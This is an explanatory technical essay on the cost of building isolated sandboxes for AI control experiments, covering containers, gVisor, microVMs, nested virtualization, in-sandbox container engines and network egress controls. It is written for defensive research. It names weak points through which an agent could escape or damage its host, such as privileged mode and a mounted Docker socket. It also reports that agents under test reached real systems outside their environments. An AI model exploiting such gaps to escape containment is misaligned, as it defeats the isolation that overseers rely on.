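# The engineering cost of sandboxing realistic infrastructure for AI control experiments

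## What a control experiment on realistic infrastructure consists of

AI control is a field of AI safety research on how people can keep oversight of an AI system even if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its usual method is the control experiment, in which researchers put an AI agent (a language model that can issue commands and read the results) into a test environment, run it many times, and count how often it does something unsafe under given safeguards. In the simplest experiments, the environment is little more than a folder containing a programming exercise, but more realistic experiments use a working software system, with a database and several other programs running side by side. Every repetition then needs its own copy of that system, which someone has to build, start, keep stable, pay for and remove. The expense limits how many repetitions researchers can run, and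 therefore how precisely they can estimate safety.

### What the experiment estimates

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, publishes ControlArena, a software library for control experiments. UK AISI's *Introducing ControlArena* describes an experiment as taking place in a "setting", a simulated environment where the agent has legitimate work to do (the main tasks) and opportunities to pursue a harmful objective (the side tasks). A control setting consists of the environment, the tasks and the scoring, and researchers can reuse it across experiments. An episode is one run of the agent, from a fresh environment to its final state.

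Each episode is scored on whether the agent completed its work and whether a safety failure occurred. Researchers can instruct the agent to attempt the side task, in which case the rate of safety failures measures how much the safeguards let through and is little evidence of how inclined the agent is to misbehave.

Both results have to be checkable, which is hard. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research*, an essay from Redwood Research, attributes a substantial part of the difficulty of control research to building the settings. The essay is mostly about designing tasks, such as finding work that strong models can do and weaker ones cannot. Running the servers is additional work.

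A single episode gives one yes-or-no result on safety, which is very little evidence. A language model's output is partly random, so the same agent may repair a fault in ten commands in one episode and issue a hundred aimless commands in the next. Tasks also differ, and unsafe outcomes may be rare. If they occur in one episode out of twenty, a batch of ten episodes will more often than not contain none. Researchers also tend to want comparisons, and testing three agents under four sets of safeguards takes twelve experiments, each with its own episodes.

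### Containers, virtual machines and clusters

The kernel is the core of an operating system. It controls the hardware and divides memory and processor time among the other programs. A container is an isolated group of processes that has its own filesystem but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on, called the host. To the programs inside, the container looks much like a separate computer. Chandramouli, Souppaya and Scarfone (2017), in *NIST Guidance on Application Container Security*, define an image as the package of files that a container needs to run. Starting a container doesn't change the image, so many containers can start from the same files.

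A virtual machine imitates a whole computer in software. According to Docker's *Use containers to Build, Share and Run your applications*, each virtual machine includes a full copy of an operating system, while containers on one host share a kernel. Virtual machines therefore use more resources, and they isolate their contents more strictly. Either can serve as a sandbox, the isolated environment in which the agent's commands run.

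An experiment too large for one computer runs on a cluster, a group of machines managed together. Software called an orchestrator tracks the free capacity on each machine and assigns containers to machines. Kubernetes is a widely used orchestrator, and the smallest unit it starts and removes is the pod, a set of one or more containers that always run on the same machine and share a network address and storage. Pods are designed to be disposable. According to Kubernetes' *Pods*, a pod stays on its machine until it finishes, someone deletes it, the system evicts it for lack of resources, or the machine fails. Experimenters plan for pods to finish or be deleted, but eviction and machine failure cut an episode short unexpectedly.

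### One episode in a web shop

A hypothetical web shop can serve as the example throughout. It consists of six services, a service being a program that runs continuously and answers requests from other programs:

- The web application produces the pages that customers see.
- The API (application programming interface) applies the rules on prices, stock and discounts.
- The database holds products, customers and orders.
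- The queue stores jobs that can wait, such as confirmation emails.
- The cache keeps copies of frequently requested data in memory.
- The build server turns changed source code into a new version of the shop.

Each service runs in its own container, as is common for applications of this type. Suppose customers complain that a discount code is applied twice when they reload the payment page. The agent has to find the bug, fix it, build the new version and leave the shop running.

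Before the first episode, the machine must download the six images from a registry, a central store for images, or build them from written instructions. ControlArena leaves this work to Inspect, UK AISI's open-source framework for testing AI systems. Because downloading or building images is resource-intensive, Inspect does it once for each distinct environment definition rather than once per episode, according to UK AISI's *Sandboxes*. On a cluster, each machine that has never hosted the shop still needs its own copies, which reduces the saving.

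The services then start in a sandbox. Inspect creates a separate one for each episode, even when all the episodes use the same definition, so that one agent cannot disturb another's shop. UK AISI's *Sandboxing* shows how to describe several services in a single Compose file, a text file that lists each container with its image, memory and processor limits, and network connections. The shop's file would have six entries and an internal network that connects the services to each other but not to the internet. On Kubernetes, the natural equivalent would be six pods, because the project recommends putting several containers in one pod only if they are tightly coupled. The limits need to be set carefully, because the kernel kills processes in a container that exceeds its memory limit, and a container that reaches its processor limit slows down.

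At this point the shop has no products and no customers. Inspect copies the task's files into the sandbox and then runs a setup script. In this example, the script would fill the database with a few months of orders and install the version of the API that contains the discount fault. Chandramouli and colleagues recommend keeping data outside the containers, so that a new version of a program finds everything the old version stored. That is sound practice for a real shop, but in an experiment, storage left over from an earlier episode would expose the next agent to changes made during that episode.

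A process that has started may not be ready to answer requests. The database may still be loading when the API tries to connect to it. Kubernetes handles this with readiness probes, which Packt's *Testing in a live cluster* describes as health checks that must succeed before a pod receives traffic. A typical probe requests a web page and waits for a valid reply. Six services can each pass their probes and still fail to work together, so a cautious experimenter would also place a test order from beginning to end. If the agent begins too early, its first commands run into errors unrelated to the discount code, and it may spend the rest of the episode investigating them.

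The agent then reads the complaint, searches the source code, looks at the logs, queries the database, edits the API, starts a build, restarts a service and tries a purchase. Most of these steps leave traces, so after forty commands no two copies of the shop are likely to be in exactly the same state. All six services stay in memory while the model computes its next step, whether or not anything is using them.

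Scoring comes before removal because the checks need the shop to be running. The scoring program could place an order with the discount code, read the charged amount from the database and run the project's own tests. It also has to check for whatever the setting defines as a safety failure. The evidence may be in a file, a database record, a queued job or the build server's output, and a scorer that reads only the source code would miss the last three.

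The last step is to remove the containers, their network and their stored data. Inspect cleans up after each episode and again after the whole batch, since an interruption can leave the first cleanup unfinished. Researchers can remove anything left after both by running a command by hand.

### The same stages for a single function

By contrast, a task that asks for one function, such as one that returns the longest word in a sentence, needs only one short-lived container. If the researcher supplies no environment definition, Inspect starts a container from a standard Python image without network access. There is no data to load and no second service to wait for. Scoring means calling the function on some test sentences, and nothing in the container is worth keeping afterwards.

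Control research has used both kinds of task. Redwood's first control study used APPS, a collection of programming problems. *Why it's hard to make settings for high-stakes control research* reports that the settings for later projects were much harder to construct than expected. ControlArena's settings range from simple programming problems to the codebases of larger infrastructure, and UK AISI says researchers can move from the simple to the realistic with minimal changes to their code. That may well be true of the code that describes the experiment, but the load on the machines increases substantially. Thirty episodes run in parallel occupy 30 containers for the function and 180 for the web shop.

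### What "realistic" can mean

Researchers call a setting realistic for several reasons, which do not always occur together. The agent may work on real code, with thousands of files and undocumented past decisions. It may work with several live services, where changing one can cause errors in another. It may have administrator rights, as many human engineers do, which let it install software, restart services and change the configuration, but also let it break the environment for the rest of the episode. The system may have persistent state, so that what the agent did an hour ago still affects what it sees now. The tasks may also be long. Each property makes an episode more informative about real deployments, but adds to the work of supplying a fresh copy of the environment.

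*LinuxArena*, a control setting presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, has ten public and ten private multi-service environments, with 906 ordinary work tasks. Those tasks are probably all in the public environments, because the LinuxArena documentation lists between 84 and 100 main tasks for each of those ten, 918 in all.

The multi-service environments in the catalogue also vary in structure. One processes recordings. It resembles the web shop and has a gateway, a worker, a queue, a cache, a database and a separate store for large files. Another collects web pages using a database and a cache, and runs all its services inside a single container. This makes it simpler to create and delete as a unit, although its services still have to start and find each other. A third, a social media application, has no separate development server, and the agent's changes take effect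 directly in the running program.

### Where the agent runs

With Inspect, the agent runs outside the sandbox. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* describes an architecture in which Inspect also stays outside and sends commands in. Inspect passes the conversation so far to the model, the model replies with a command, Inspect has the sandbox execute it, and Inspect adds the output to the conversation. This repeats until the agent finishes or reaches a limit. Because only the requested command runs inside, the web shop needs neither a copy of the model nor a connection to the company that hosts it. A researcher can also exchange one type of sandbox for another without rewriting the agent.

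Under this arrangement, every command depends on a connection that can fail, so Inspect sorts errors into two groups. An expected error, such as a missing file, is returned to the model, which can try something else. An unexpected error, such as a lost connection to a remote container, ends the episode with an error status and is not reported to the model. For timeouts, UK AISI lets the software behind each sandbox report whether the command ran past its deadline or the sandbox did not respond. A scorer can then avoid counting a broken sandbox as a failure by the agent.

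The toolkit connects Inspect to three kinds of sandbox: Docker Compose for groups of containers, Kubernetes for larger and more complex environments, and Proxmox for virtual machines. On a single machine, the Docker version by default runs at most twice as many sandboxes at once as there are processors, and UK AISI warns that overloading the container software leads to instability and failed evaluations. The Kubernetes plugin allows more sandboxes to run at once. UK AISI's *A Kubernetes Sandbox Environment for Inspect* describes the plugin as designed around the institute's own infrastructure, so other organisations may have to adapt it. The plugin also requires an existing cluster, and a research group without one must first build it and find people to run it.

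Researchers can instead rent the sandboxes. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Sandboxes* package runs each episode's sandbox on one of two commercial providers, Daytona or Modal, while Inspect runs on the researcher's own computer. Either provider could host a single-function task, but only the Daytona connection accepts an environment with several services, such as the web shop. It does so by running a container engine and the containers it manages inside the sandbox, a setup called container-in-container.

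### Where the cost arises

Most published measurements of such costs come from training and evaluating coding agents, whose episodes pass through similar stages, and few come from control experiments. The web shop's costs have five sources: isolation, startup, instability, duration and repetition. An agent with administrator rights needs a stricter boundary than a function that sorts words, and stricter boundaries use more memory and restrict where the shop can run. Startup involves images, services, data and readiness checks, all before the agent's first command. Instability wastes episodes already paid for, sometimes many at once, because a critical fault on one machine brings down every pod on it, according to Kubernetes' *Workloads*. The six services occupy a machine for as long as the agent works, including the time it spends waiting for the model. Repetition multiplies the other four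 costs by the number of episodes the estimate requires.

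## Isolating the environment: containers, virtual machines and nesting

Isolation is the first of the five costs to settle because it determines which machines can host the web shop and how many copies fit on each. The agent has administrator rights and nobody knows in advance which commands it will issue, so the boundary around the shop has to hold against any of them. Inside the boundary, the database, the build server and the other services should still behave as they would on an ordinary Linux machine, or the experiment will partly measure how the agent copes with a faulty environment.

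Sandboxes differ mainly in which kernel handles requests from the programs inside. To read a disk, send data over a network or start another program, a program must make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. The processor then switches from the program to the kernel, which checks the request, carries it out and returns a result. A single purchase in the web shop involves many system calls across the six services.

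### Ordinary containers

In an ordinary container, a system call goes straight to the host's kernel. The kernel uses namespaces to give each container its own view of processes, files and network connections. It can also apply filters such as seccomp, which blocks system calls the container doesn't need. According to gVisor's developers, whose software is a stricter alternative, these tools limit what a program can reach, but the program can still call the kernel that enforces those limits. A flaw in that kernel therefore weakens the boundary around every container on the machine.

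Nearly all Linux software works in a container, because a real Linux kernel handles its system calls. The exceptions are programs that load their own kernel modules or change settings that apply to the whole machine. The slowdown is negligible because programs call the kernel directly.

Some very large operations accept a shared kernel. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon service that created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 coding-agent training runs in two weeks. All were ordinary containers in which the agent's code ran as root, the Linux administrator account. The containers had no seccomp profile. They also had no separate user namespace, so the kernel treated root inside the container as root on the host, though with reduced powers. The engineers treat the agents' code as untrusted but do not claim protection against a malicious neighbour on the same machine.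 They decided against a microVM for each sandbox because it would have required physical servers or nested virtualization, and against gVisor because it only partly supports the packet filter they use to block outgoing traffic.

That may be a reasonable trade-off for training on programming exercises, but it is harder to justify in a control experiment, where researchers may have instructed the agent to pursue a harmful objective.

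### gVisor

gVisor is an open-source sandbox from Google that puts a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, called the Sentry, is an ordinary program. It runs in user space, the part of the system where programs have no direct control over the hardware.

When the shop's API reads a file of discount rules, it makes the usual system call, which gVisor intercepts and redirects to the Sentry. gVisor's documentation explains that the Sentry has its own implementation of system calls, memory management and threads, and does not pass the call on to the host. The Sentry cannot open files outside the sandbox, so it requests them from the Gofer, a separate process that gVisor starts with each container. The Sentry does make some host calls to keep itself running, and gVisor's *Security Model* describes how the design restricts these to a small set. To attack the host, a program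 in the sandbox would first have to compromise the Sentry, and could then make only those host calls.

With gVisor, the container still shares the host kernel but no longer has direct access to it. Intercepting each system call adds steps, and the number depends on the method of interception. *Platform Portability* (Lewis and Pratt, 2020) describes the two methods gVisor could then use, which were ptrace, a Linux debugging facility, and KVM, the hypervisor (software that runs virtual machines) built into Linux. A later method, Systrap, performs better than ptrace. According to the hosting company Northflank, Systrap works on any Linux host, but KVM is faster on physical servers.

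gVisor doesn't depend on virtualization hardware, so it runs on inexpensive rented machines. Agent Sandbox's *gVisor Isolation*, part of the documentation of an open-source sandbox manager for Kubernetes, shows that a pod needs only one extra line in its definition to use gVisor. The cluster needs more preparation. On a standard cluster, Google Cloud's *Harden workload isolation with GKE Sandbox* requires a separate group of machines with a specific operating-system image, and an operator who wants to stop using gVisor there has to delete the whole group. Developers using gVisor or Kata also lose some conveniences. For example, they cannot forward a port directly from a pod to their own computer, so Agent Sandbox supplies a separate router.

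Compatibility is the larger problem. The Sentry imitates most Linux system calls, but not all of them and not in every detail. A missing call usually produces an error that an engineer can find, but a small difference in behaviour is worse because the database might start normally and fail forty commands later, when the agent appears to have caused the failure.

Measurements of gVisor's overhead on agents are scarce. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) reports on nine agents at a healthcare technology company, where gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads roughly 20 to 40% slower. Maiti considers this acceptable because a reply from the model takes 500 to 3,000 milliseconds and file operations rarely delay it. The web shop reads and writes files much more than these agents do, especially during a build, so this conclusion only partly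 applies to it.

Even so, many episodes are spent mostly waiting for the model. Yan and colleagues found that this waiting took up 74–91% of a sandbox's lifetime in sampled traces from Amazon's training runs. If gVisor made everything else 30% slower (a hypothetical figure), an episode would last about 3–8% longer. That is tolerable unless a slow build exceeds a command's time limit.

### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

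A microVM gives the sandbox a real Linux kernel of its own. The host runs a virtual machine monitor, a program that creates the virtual machine and imitates its disk, network card and other devices. Firecracker, a monitor developed at Amazon, imitates very few devices. Kata Containers is an open-source project that runs each pod in a small virtual machine, while Kubernetes still manages it as a pod. Kata can use several monitors, including Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor.

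When the API opens its file of discount rules in a microVM, the sandbox's own kernel handles the system call. If the contents are already in memory, the host does nothing. If they are on disk, the sandbox's kernel sends a request to the virtual disk, the processor stops the virtual machine and hands control to the hypervisor, and the monitor fetches the data from the host. The host therefore handles a narrow range of device requests instead of several hundred kinds of system call. The sandboxes still share the physical processor and memory, the hypervisor and the host kernel.

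The difference rarely affects Linux programs, but it does change their connections to the surrounding cluster. Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* lists several limits of Kata on the Azure cloud. Storage may handle fewer operations per second than with ordinary containers, pods cannot use the host's network directly, and some storage drivers do not work. Memory limits also need attention, because Kata runs its own components both on the host and inside the virtual machine. Microsoft warns that this may make memory and processor management behave in unfamiliar ways.

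Memory often runs out first. On one type of Amazon server, Yan and colleagues had enough processor capacity for 46 sandboxes but only enough memory for 21, at 8 GiB each. If each microVM needed a hypothetical 0.5 GiB more, the same server would hold 19 or 20. The number of virtual machines depends on how the experimenter groups the shop's services into pods. Kata creates one virtual machine per pod, so running the six services in separate pods takes six kernels per episode, or 180 for thirty parallel episodes. Putting all six services in one pod would reduce the total to thirty.

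A full virtual machine handles system calls the same way as a microVM, but it also imitates a computer's firmware and a wider range of devices, and it usually runs more background services. It therefore uses more memory and takes longer to start. It is not clearly a stronger boundary, because each additional imitated device adds host code that processes requests from inside the machine. Its advantage is realism, since an experiment may need Windows, a particular kernel version or an agent that repairs a machine's boot process. UK AISI's Proxmox plugin serves cases like these. The web shop consists entirely of Linux services, so it does not need a full virtual machine.

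### Virtual machines inside rented virtual machines

Hypervisors depend on processor features (VT-x on Intel chips, AMD-V on AMD chips) that run a virtual machine directly on the processor and return control to the hypervisor when the machine attempts a privileged operation. Researchers who own a server can use these features. But a rented cloud machine is usually a virtual machine itself, and the provider's hypervisor may not expose them, in which case Firecracker and Kata cannot run there.

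One solution is to rent bare metal, a whole physical server without the provider's hypervisor. The other is nested virtualization, in which the provider makes the processor's virtualization features available inside the rented machine. In cloud documentation, L0 is the physical host with the provider's hypervisor, L1 is the rented machine with a second hypervisor, and L2 is the virtual machine inside it, here the microVM that contains the web shop.

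Suppose the database in L2 writes an order to disk:

1. The database makes a system call, and the kernel in L2 prepares the write and notifies its virtual disk.
2. The notification makes the processor stop L2. The processor recognises only one hypervisor at the bottom, so control goes to L0, not to L1.
3. L0 works out that the event belongs to a virtual machine managed by L1 and wakes L1's hypervisor with a record of what happened.
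4. The monitor in L1 performs the write. L1's own disk may be virtual too, in which case L0 has to step in again.
5. L1's hypervisor tries to resume L2. Resuming a virtual machine is a privileged operation, so control returns to L0, which checks the request, combines L1's settings with its own and restarts L2.

Nesting turns one interruption into several, although processors and hypervisors have shortcuts for some of these steps. It affects pure calculation less than disk writes, network traffic and timers, because calculation runs directly on the processor without involving either hypervisor. The web shop uses all three heavily, and a build combines calculation with thousands of small file operations.

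Google Cloud warns that nested virtual machines may lose 10% or more of their performance on CPU-bound work, and possibly more on I/O-bound work. This is general guidance and not a benchmark of any particular application, so a research group would have to measure the slowdown in its own setting.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives no percentage, but *Use nested virtualization to run hypervisors in Amazon EC2 instances*, the current guide for its machine rental service EC2, recommends that customers with performance-sensitive work evaluate bare metal. AWS doesn't charge extra for nesting. It introduced the option in February 2026, according to AWS re:Post, Amazon's site for questions and technical articles. Until then, according to InfoQ (2026), EC2 customers who needed virtualization had to rent bare metal, and many developers resorted to Mac machines because they were the smallest and cheapest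 physical servers on offer.

On Azure, support for nested virtualization depends on the machine size. As of July 2026, Agent Sandbox requires a size that supports it to run Kata on Azure. On Microsoft's support forum, Microsoft Q&A, an answer to *Create Azure burstable VM with nested virtualization* excludes the inexpensive "burstable" machines, and an answer to *How to create an ARM VM with nested virtualization support in Azure* (2025) excludes those with Arm processors.

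| Provider | Machines that support nesting | Machines that do not |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | Listed Intel families, including M7i, M8i, C7i, C8i, R7i and R8i | All others, including Amazon's Arm-based Graviton machines |
| Google Cloud | Intel machines other than E2, and the AMD-based N4D | E2, Arm, and AMD other than N4D |
| Azure, according to Agent Sandbox and Microsoft Q&A | Certain sizes, such as the Dsv5 series | Burstable sizes, and Arm as of April 2025 |

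A group that chooses microVMs thus gives up some of the cheaper machines. It also takes on maintenance, because AWS secures its own hypervisor and the separation between rented machines but leaves the inner hypervisor and everything inside it to the customer. Bare metal avoids nested hypervisors, but the smallest unit a group can rent is an entire server. A group that runs episodes in batches, with days between them, either pays for an idle server or repeatedly rents and prepares a new one.

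To get around the problem, Microsoft has been testing Direct Virtualization, which it offered in limited preview in December 2025. The rented machine sends a request to Azure's own hypervisor, which creates the inner virtual machine beside the rented one instead of inside it. The web shop's disk writes would then pass through one hypervisor. Microsoft advertises lower latency and fast data access, but these are the vendor's claims about a preview.

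### A container engine inside the sandbox

Many sandbox services supply one pod or one virtual machine for each episode. The shop's Compose file describes six containers, so the sandbox has to run its own container engine, such as Docker. This background program fetches images, starts containers and connects them to networks. The agent also needs it if the task involves building a new version of the API and restarting it.

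A container engine running inside another container needs more rights than an ordinary container has. It has to mount filesystems, create network interfaces, write firewall rules and set memory limits for the containers it manages, and by default the kernel blocks such requests from inside a container. Docker's privileged mode allows them by granting the outer container all of the kernel's administrative powers, giving it access to the host's devices and switching off the usual filters.

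With a shared kernel, those powers apply to the host. Privileged mode keeps processes and files looking separate but removes much of what enforces the separation. An agent trying to free disk space or reset a firewall could accidentally damage the other 29 episodes on the machine, and little would stop an agent from causing damage deliberately.

Some developers avoid a second engine by giving the sandbox access to the host's engine. Docker accepts instructions through a socket, a special file that other programs can write to, and developers can easily mount that file in a container. An agent that can use the socket can start, stop and inspect every container on the machine. It can start a new container with any of the host's directories attached, which in effect makes it an administrator of the host. The method also interferes with experiments because the shop's containers run beside the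 sandbox instead of inside it. Containers from different episodes can clash over names and ports, and deleting the sandbox leaves the shop's containers running.

A rootless engine runs with fewer privileges. It uses an ordinary user account, and the kernel treats "root" inside its containers as an unprivileged user outside them, so a mistake or a deliberate attack can do much less damage. But the outer container must still let the engine create namespaces, which default filters often forbid, and network traffic may have to go through user space, which is slower. Some images also need privileges that the engine cannot grant, and the containers still share the host's kernel.

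An engine inside a microVM can run in privileged mode, because the kernel it controls belongs to that episode alone. If the agent deletes the firewall rules or fills the disk, it breaks its own web shop, which is a legitimate result of the experiment. All six services share one additional kernel, and the Compose file works largely as written. On rented machines, this setup requires bare metal or nested virtualization.

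### How Reflection changed its sandboxes

Reflection, which develops AI models and publishes their parameters, dealt with much of this while training its Beam model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a sandbox service that ran on more than twenty clusters across two cloud providers and four regions. Each sandbox was a pod used for training, evaluation or generating synthetic data. Reflection was not running control experiments, but its environments resemble those of the web shop.

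Reflection began with gVisor alone. As the team added more complicated tasks, including groups of containers run with Docker Compose, a growing subset ran into gaps in gVisor's Linux compatibility and what the team calls "subtle behavioral bugs". Some of these tasks came from outside benchmarks that the company considered high-priority. Reflection moved the affected tasks to Kata Containers with Cloud Hypervisor, which it describes as a nearly drop-in replacement that reproduces Linux behaviour more faithfully, and kept gVisor for its other sandboxes.

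The *Beam Model Technical Report* does not say how large the subset was or how much memory or time the Kata sandboxes added, so it does not show whether the change added much overhead. It is better evidence on compatibility, because the team ended up maintaining two runtimes despite a strong incentive to keep one. If a control experiment runs half its tasks under gVisor and half under Kata, a difference in the agent's behaviour between the two halves may come from the runtime. Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable if each task always uses the same runtime.

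Running containers inside the sandbox also created a problem with repeated image downloads. In the multi-container tasks, the agent's commands run in one container, while supporting containers host services that the agent may use but should not modify directly. The inner Docker engine in each short-lived sandbox starts with empty storage, so it would normally download and unpack the image of every service, then lose them all when the episode ends. Storing images on the host doesn't help if the inner engine still downloads and unpacks its own copies.

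If the web shop's six images totaled a hypothetical 3 GB, downloading them for every episode would transfer 3,000 GB over a thousand episodes. Downloading them once to each of twenty machines would transfer 60 GB.

Reflection solved this by having the host fetch the images and mount their contents in the sandbox as read-only volumes. A small loader inside the sandbox then presents the mounted files to the inner engine as an already unpacked image. Alongside the files, Reflection supplies other information the loader needs, such as the default command and user. The inner engine can start the service without contacting a registry, so the sandbox doesn't need a network connection or a password to get the image. Many sandboxes can use the same files.

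Reflection distinguishes its arrangement from letting the agent itself use Docker, but the web shop's agent needs Docker to build and restart services. Giving the agent control of the inner engine also gives it control of every container that engine manages, so a scoring program or log collector that has to remain trustworthy would belong outside the sandbox.

### Controlling the network

A separate kernel doesn't stop a program from sending data to the internet. gVisor's developers say that a sandbox does not replace a secure architecture, since services reachable over the network may have weaknesses. Network restrictions must be built separately, and they can fail even when the virtual machine works perfectly.

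The simplest policy is an internal network like the shop's, with no route to the internet. The experimenter then has to put every library and tool the agent might need into the images in advance. This is feasible when the task is to fix a discount bug, but in an open-ended task the agent may reasonably try to install a package nobody thought of. Some existing tests also give different results without network access.

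Even a complete block takes work to install and verify. Yan and colleagues start two small containers before each sandbox to set up network rules that the agent's container cannot change. One set of rules blocks outgoing traffic, and the other restricts who may connect to the sandbox. In tests of single sandboxes, the median creation time was 2.2 seconds without the rules and 3.7 seconds with both sets.

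Their earlier versions had gaps. In one check, an unrelated pod on the cluster could run commands in sandboxes whose outgoing traffic was blocked, because nothing controlled incoming connections. In another, all six pods that carried a label denying internet access could reach the internet, because the label worked only on pods created by a modified version of the software. The service now refuses the label unless it installs the matching rules, and before scoring it tests from inside the pod whether the network is closed. The same test would be worth running before every episode of a control experiment, since reading the configuration alone would not have revealed that those six pods had internet access.

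How a sandbox blocks network traffic also affects how much time an agent loses. In Google Cloud's test of its gVisor service, a request to a forbidden address hangs until it times out because the system silently discards the data. An agent could lose several minutes of its episode this way. If the system rejects the connection instead, the agent gets an immediate error and can try something else. Reflection's network component can either discard the data or reject the connection.

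Package mirrors are a compromise between an open and a closed network. A mirror is an internal copy of a public package registry, from which the agent can install libraries without reaching the internet. Freezing the mirror at a certain date also ensures that every episode receives the same versions. Somebody has to set up a mirror for each programming language, keep it complete enough for the tasks and configure the installation tools to use it.

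Other traffic needs a list of permitted destinations. Maiti used Kubernetes' built-in network rules to restrict each type of agent to a few named services, and found the lists hard to maintain. Large internet services regularly change their IP addresses, so rules based on them go out of date. Developers also kept needing temporary exceptions.

Reflection built a more elaborate system, described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*. A component attached to each sandbox examines its traffic and opens new outgoing connections only for traffic the policy allows. The component uses gVisor's networking code but works equally well with a microVM. Permitted traffic passes through a cluster-wide service that caches frequent downloads and records which sandbox made each request. Package requests can go to an internal mirror or a chosen snapshot of a registry.

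Encryption complicates this because most internet traffic uses TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, so an intermediary can usually see where a request is going but not what it asks for. To read requests, Reflection's system decrypts the traffic and encrypts it again with its own certificate. Programs accept that certificate only if they trust its issuer, which meant adding the issuer to the operating system's list and to the separate lists of several language runtimes. Programs that keep their own list had to be handled individually, and those that accept only one specific certificate could not work with interception at all. In the web shop, a payment library might be one of these, in which case the experimenter would have to replace the payment provider with an imitation inside the sandbox.

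Inadequate isolation can cost much more than this engineering work. In 2026, agents under test at Anthropic and OpenAI reached real systems outside their test environments. Anthropic afterwards halted external cyber evaluations and paused some of its training environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

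## Starting, resetting and removing environments

Every episode needs its own copy of the web shop inside whichever boundary the experimenter chooses. A cold start means creating that copy with nothing prepared, and it lasts until the copy can execute its first command. The experimenter pays for the machine during this time, before the agent has done anything. After the episode, the experimenter has to remove the copy or reset it to its original state. Most of the figures here again come from training coding agents.

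### What happens before the first command

On a cluster, starting the shop from nothing takes seven stages:

1. If no machine has room, the cloud provider starts another one, which boots and joins the cluster.
2. The control plane, the group of programs that manages the cluster, checks the request for each pod, records it and picks a machine.
3. Network software on that machine gives the pod an address and sets up its routes and firewall rules.
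4. The machine downloads any images it lacks and unpacks them onto its disk.
5. The services boot. The database opens its files and the web application loads its libraries.
6. The setup script loads the orders and installs the version of the API with the discount fault.
7. Readiness probes, and perhaps a test order, confirm that the shop works.

A machine that recently hosted the shop can skip the first and fourth stages. The other stages repeat in every episode unless the experimenter prepares running environments in advance.

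The agent has to wait for the slowest of the six services to start. If each pod had, say, an independent 5% chance of starting slowly, about 26% of the shops would contain at least one slow pod. Most published figures are start times for single pods, so they understate the wait for an environment with several services.

Connecting to a running pod can also take time. In an early version of Sandman, Amazon's sandbox service, each sandbox had a Kubernetes Service, a stable network name that forwards traffic to a pod. Yan and colleagues found that, for pods that were already running, the median time to the first successful command was 2.3 seconds through Services and 0.05 seconds when the client connected directly to the pod's address. By default, Kubernetes also describes every Service in the environment variables of each new container. In one part of Amazon's cluster, this would have given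 a new container about 23,400 variables, so the engineers switched it off.

### Downloading images

Downloading the image is often the largest avoidable delay. Yan and colleagues examined records of 652 pods whose compressed images ranged from 1.3 to 8.4 GB. Median creation time was 17.4 seconds when the machine had to download the image and 4.1 seconds when it already had a copy. The comparison was not randomized, but the difference remained when the team compared pods with the same image, on the same machine or within the same half hour. The records probably understate the worst cases, because another 359 pods had longer downloads but no matching timing records.

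An experiment can lose whole tasks if its time limit for starting a sandbox includes the image download. In a check of 280 programming tasks, the team allowed 120 seconds for a sandbox to become ready, and nine tasks ended without a result. A control experiment with such a limit might lose the environments with the largest images more often, which would change the mix of tasks used for its safety estimate.

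Most of the downloaded data is never read. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox platform of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company. In a sample of its container images, programs read between 4.2% and 13.3% of the data. The sampled Java images, for instance, were 12.1 GB, and programs read about 1.1 GB of that. DeepSeek therefore loads images on demand. The machine keeps the list of files locally, starts the container, and fetches a file's contents from shared storage when a program first reads them. In the team's tests, a job took 1.7 times as long when the machine downloaded complete images before starting, and loading on demand reduced disk writes by 57%.

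Reflection also loads images on demand for its training sandboxes, but its *Beam Model Technical Report* says that some of the fetching then happens while commands run. In the web shop, the agent's first build might pause to fetch files and exceed its time limit. An experimenter can reduce this risk by running one build before the agent starts.

Another option is to download images in advance, but Huang and colleagues object that this only moves the work earlier, since the machine still has to transfer and store all the data. Their objection reflects the variety of DeepSeek's tasks. In one week, its containers used 11,266 base images and 102,171 separate workspaces, each holding a task's code and dependencies, and a typical image served only three sandboxes within a job.

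A control setting usually has few environments and many episodes in each, which makes downloading images in advance much more worthwhile. Suppose that 1,000 episodes of the web shop run on twenty machines, and that a download adds 13.3 seconds, the difference between Sandman's two medians. Downloading the images once per machine adds less than five minutes in total, while downloading them in every episode adds 3.7 hours. This saves time only if the sandbox can use the machine's copy, which a container engine inside the sandbox cannot do without extra work.

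How an experimenter divides the images also affects how much work each update takes. DeepSeek stores the operating system, the task's code and the agent's tools as separate layers, and combines them when a sandbox starts. In a hypothetical version of *LinuxArena* where each of the 906 ordinary tasks came as one complete image, upgrading a single tool would mean rebuilding 906 images instead of one layer.

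Some tasks don't need containers. In *SWE-MiniSandbox*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) give each programming task a private directory, hide the rest of the filesystem from the task, and unpack a Python environment of about 100 MB into the directory. They ran 128 environments in parallel while training three small models. Preparation took an average of 89–91 seconds with containers, about a quarter of the average episode, and 23–24 seconds without them, less than a tenth of the average episode.

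Unpacking then became the bottleneck because many archives competed for the same disk, so the team limited how many it unpacked at once. The method suits Python projects that need few changes to the operating system. It would be a poor fit for the web shop, which needs several services and an agent with administrator rights.

The table combines these start times with some from Sandman's comparison with three other sandbox managers: Agent Sandbox and OpenSandbox, which create pods, and CubeSandbox, which restores saved microVMs. The rows differ in hardware, software and load, so they show the range of delays but cannot be used to rank the methods.

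| What starts | Conditions | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CubeSandbox microVM | One at a time, 1 GiB of memory | 0.08 s (median) | Yan and colleagues |
| Agent Sandbox pod | One at a time, 2 GiB | 1.45 s (median) | Yan and colleagues |
| Sandman pod without network rules | One at a time, 2 GiB | 2.18 s (median) | Yan and colleagues |
| OpenSandbox pod | One at a time, 2 GiB | 2.46 s (median) | Yan and colleagues |
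| Sandman pod with a large task image | Image already on the machine | 4.1 s (median) | Yan and colleagues |
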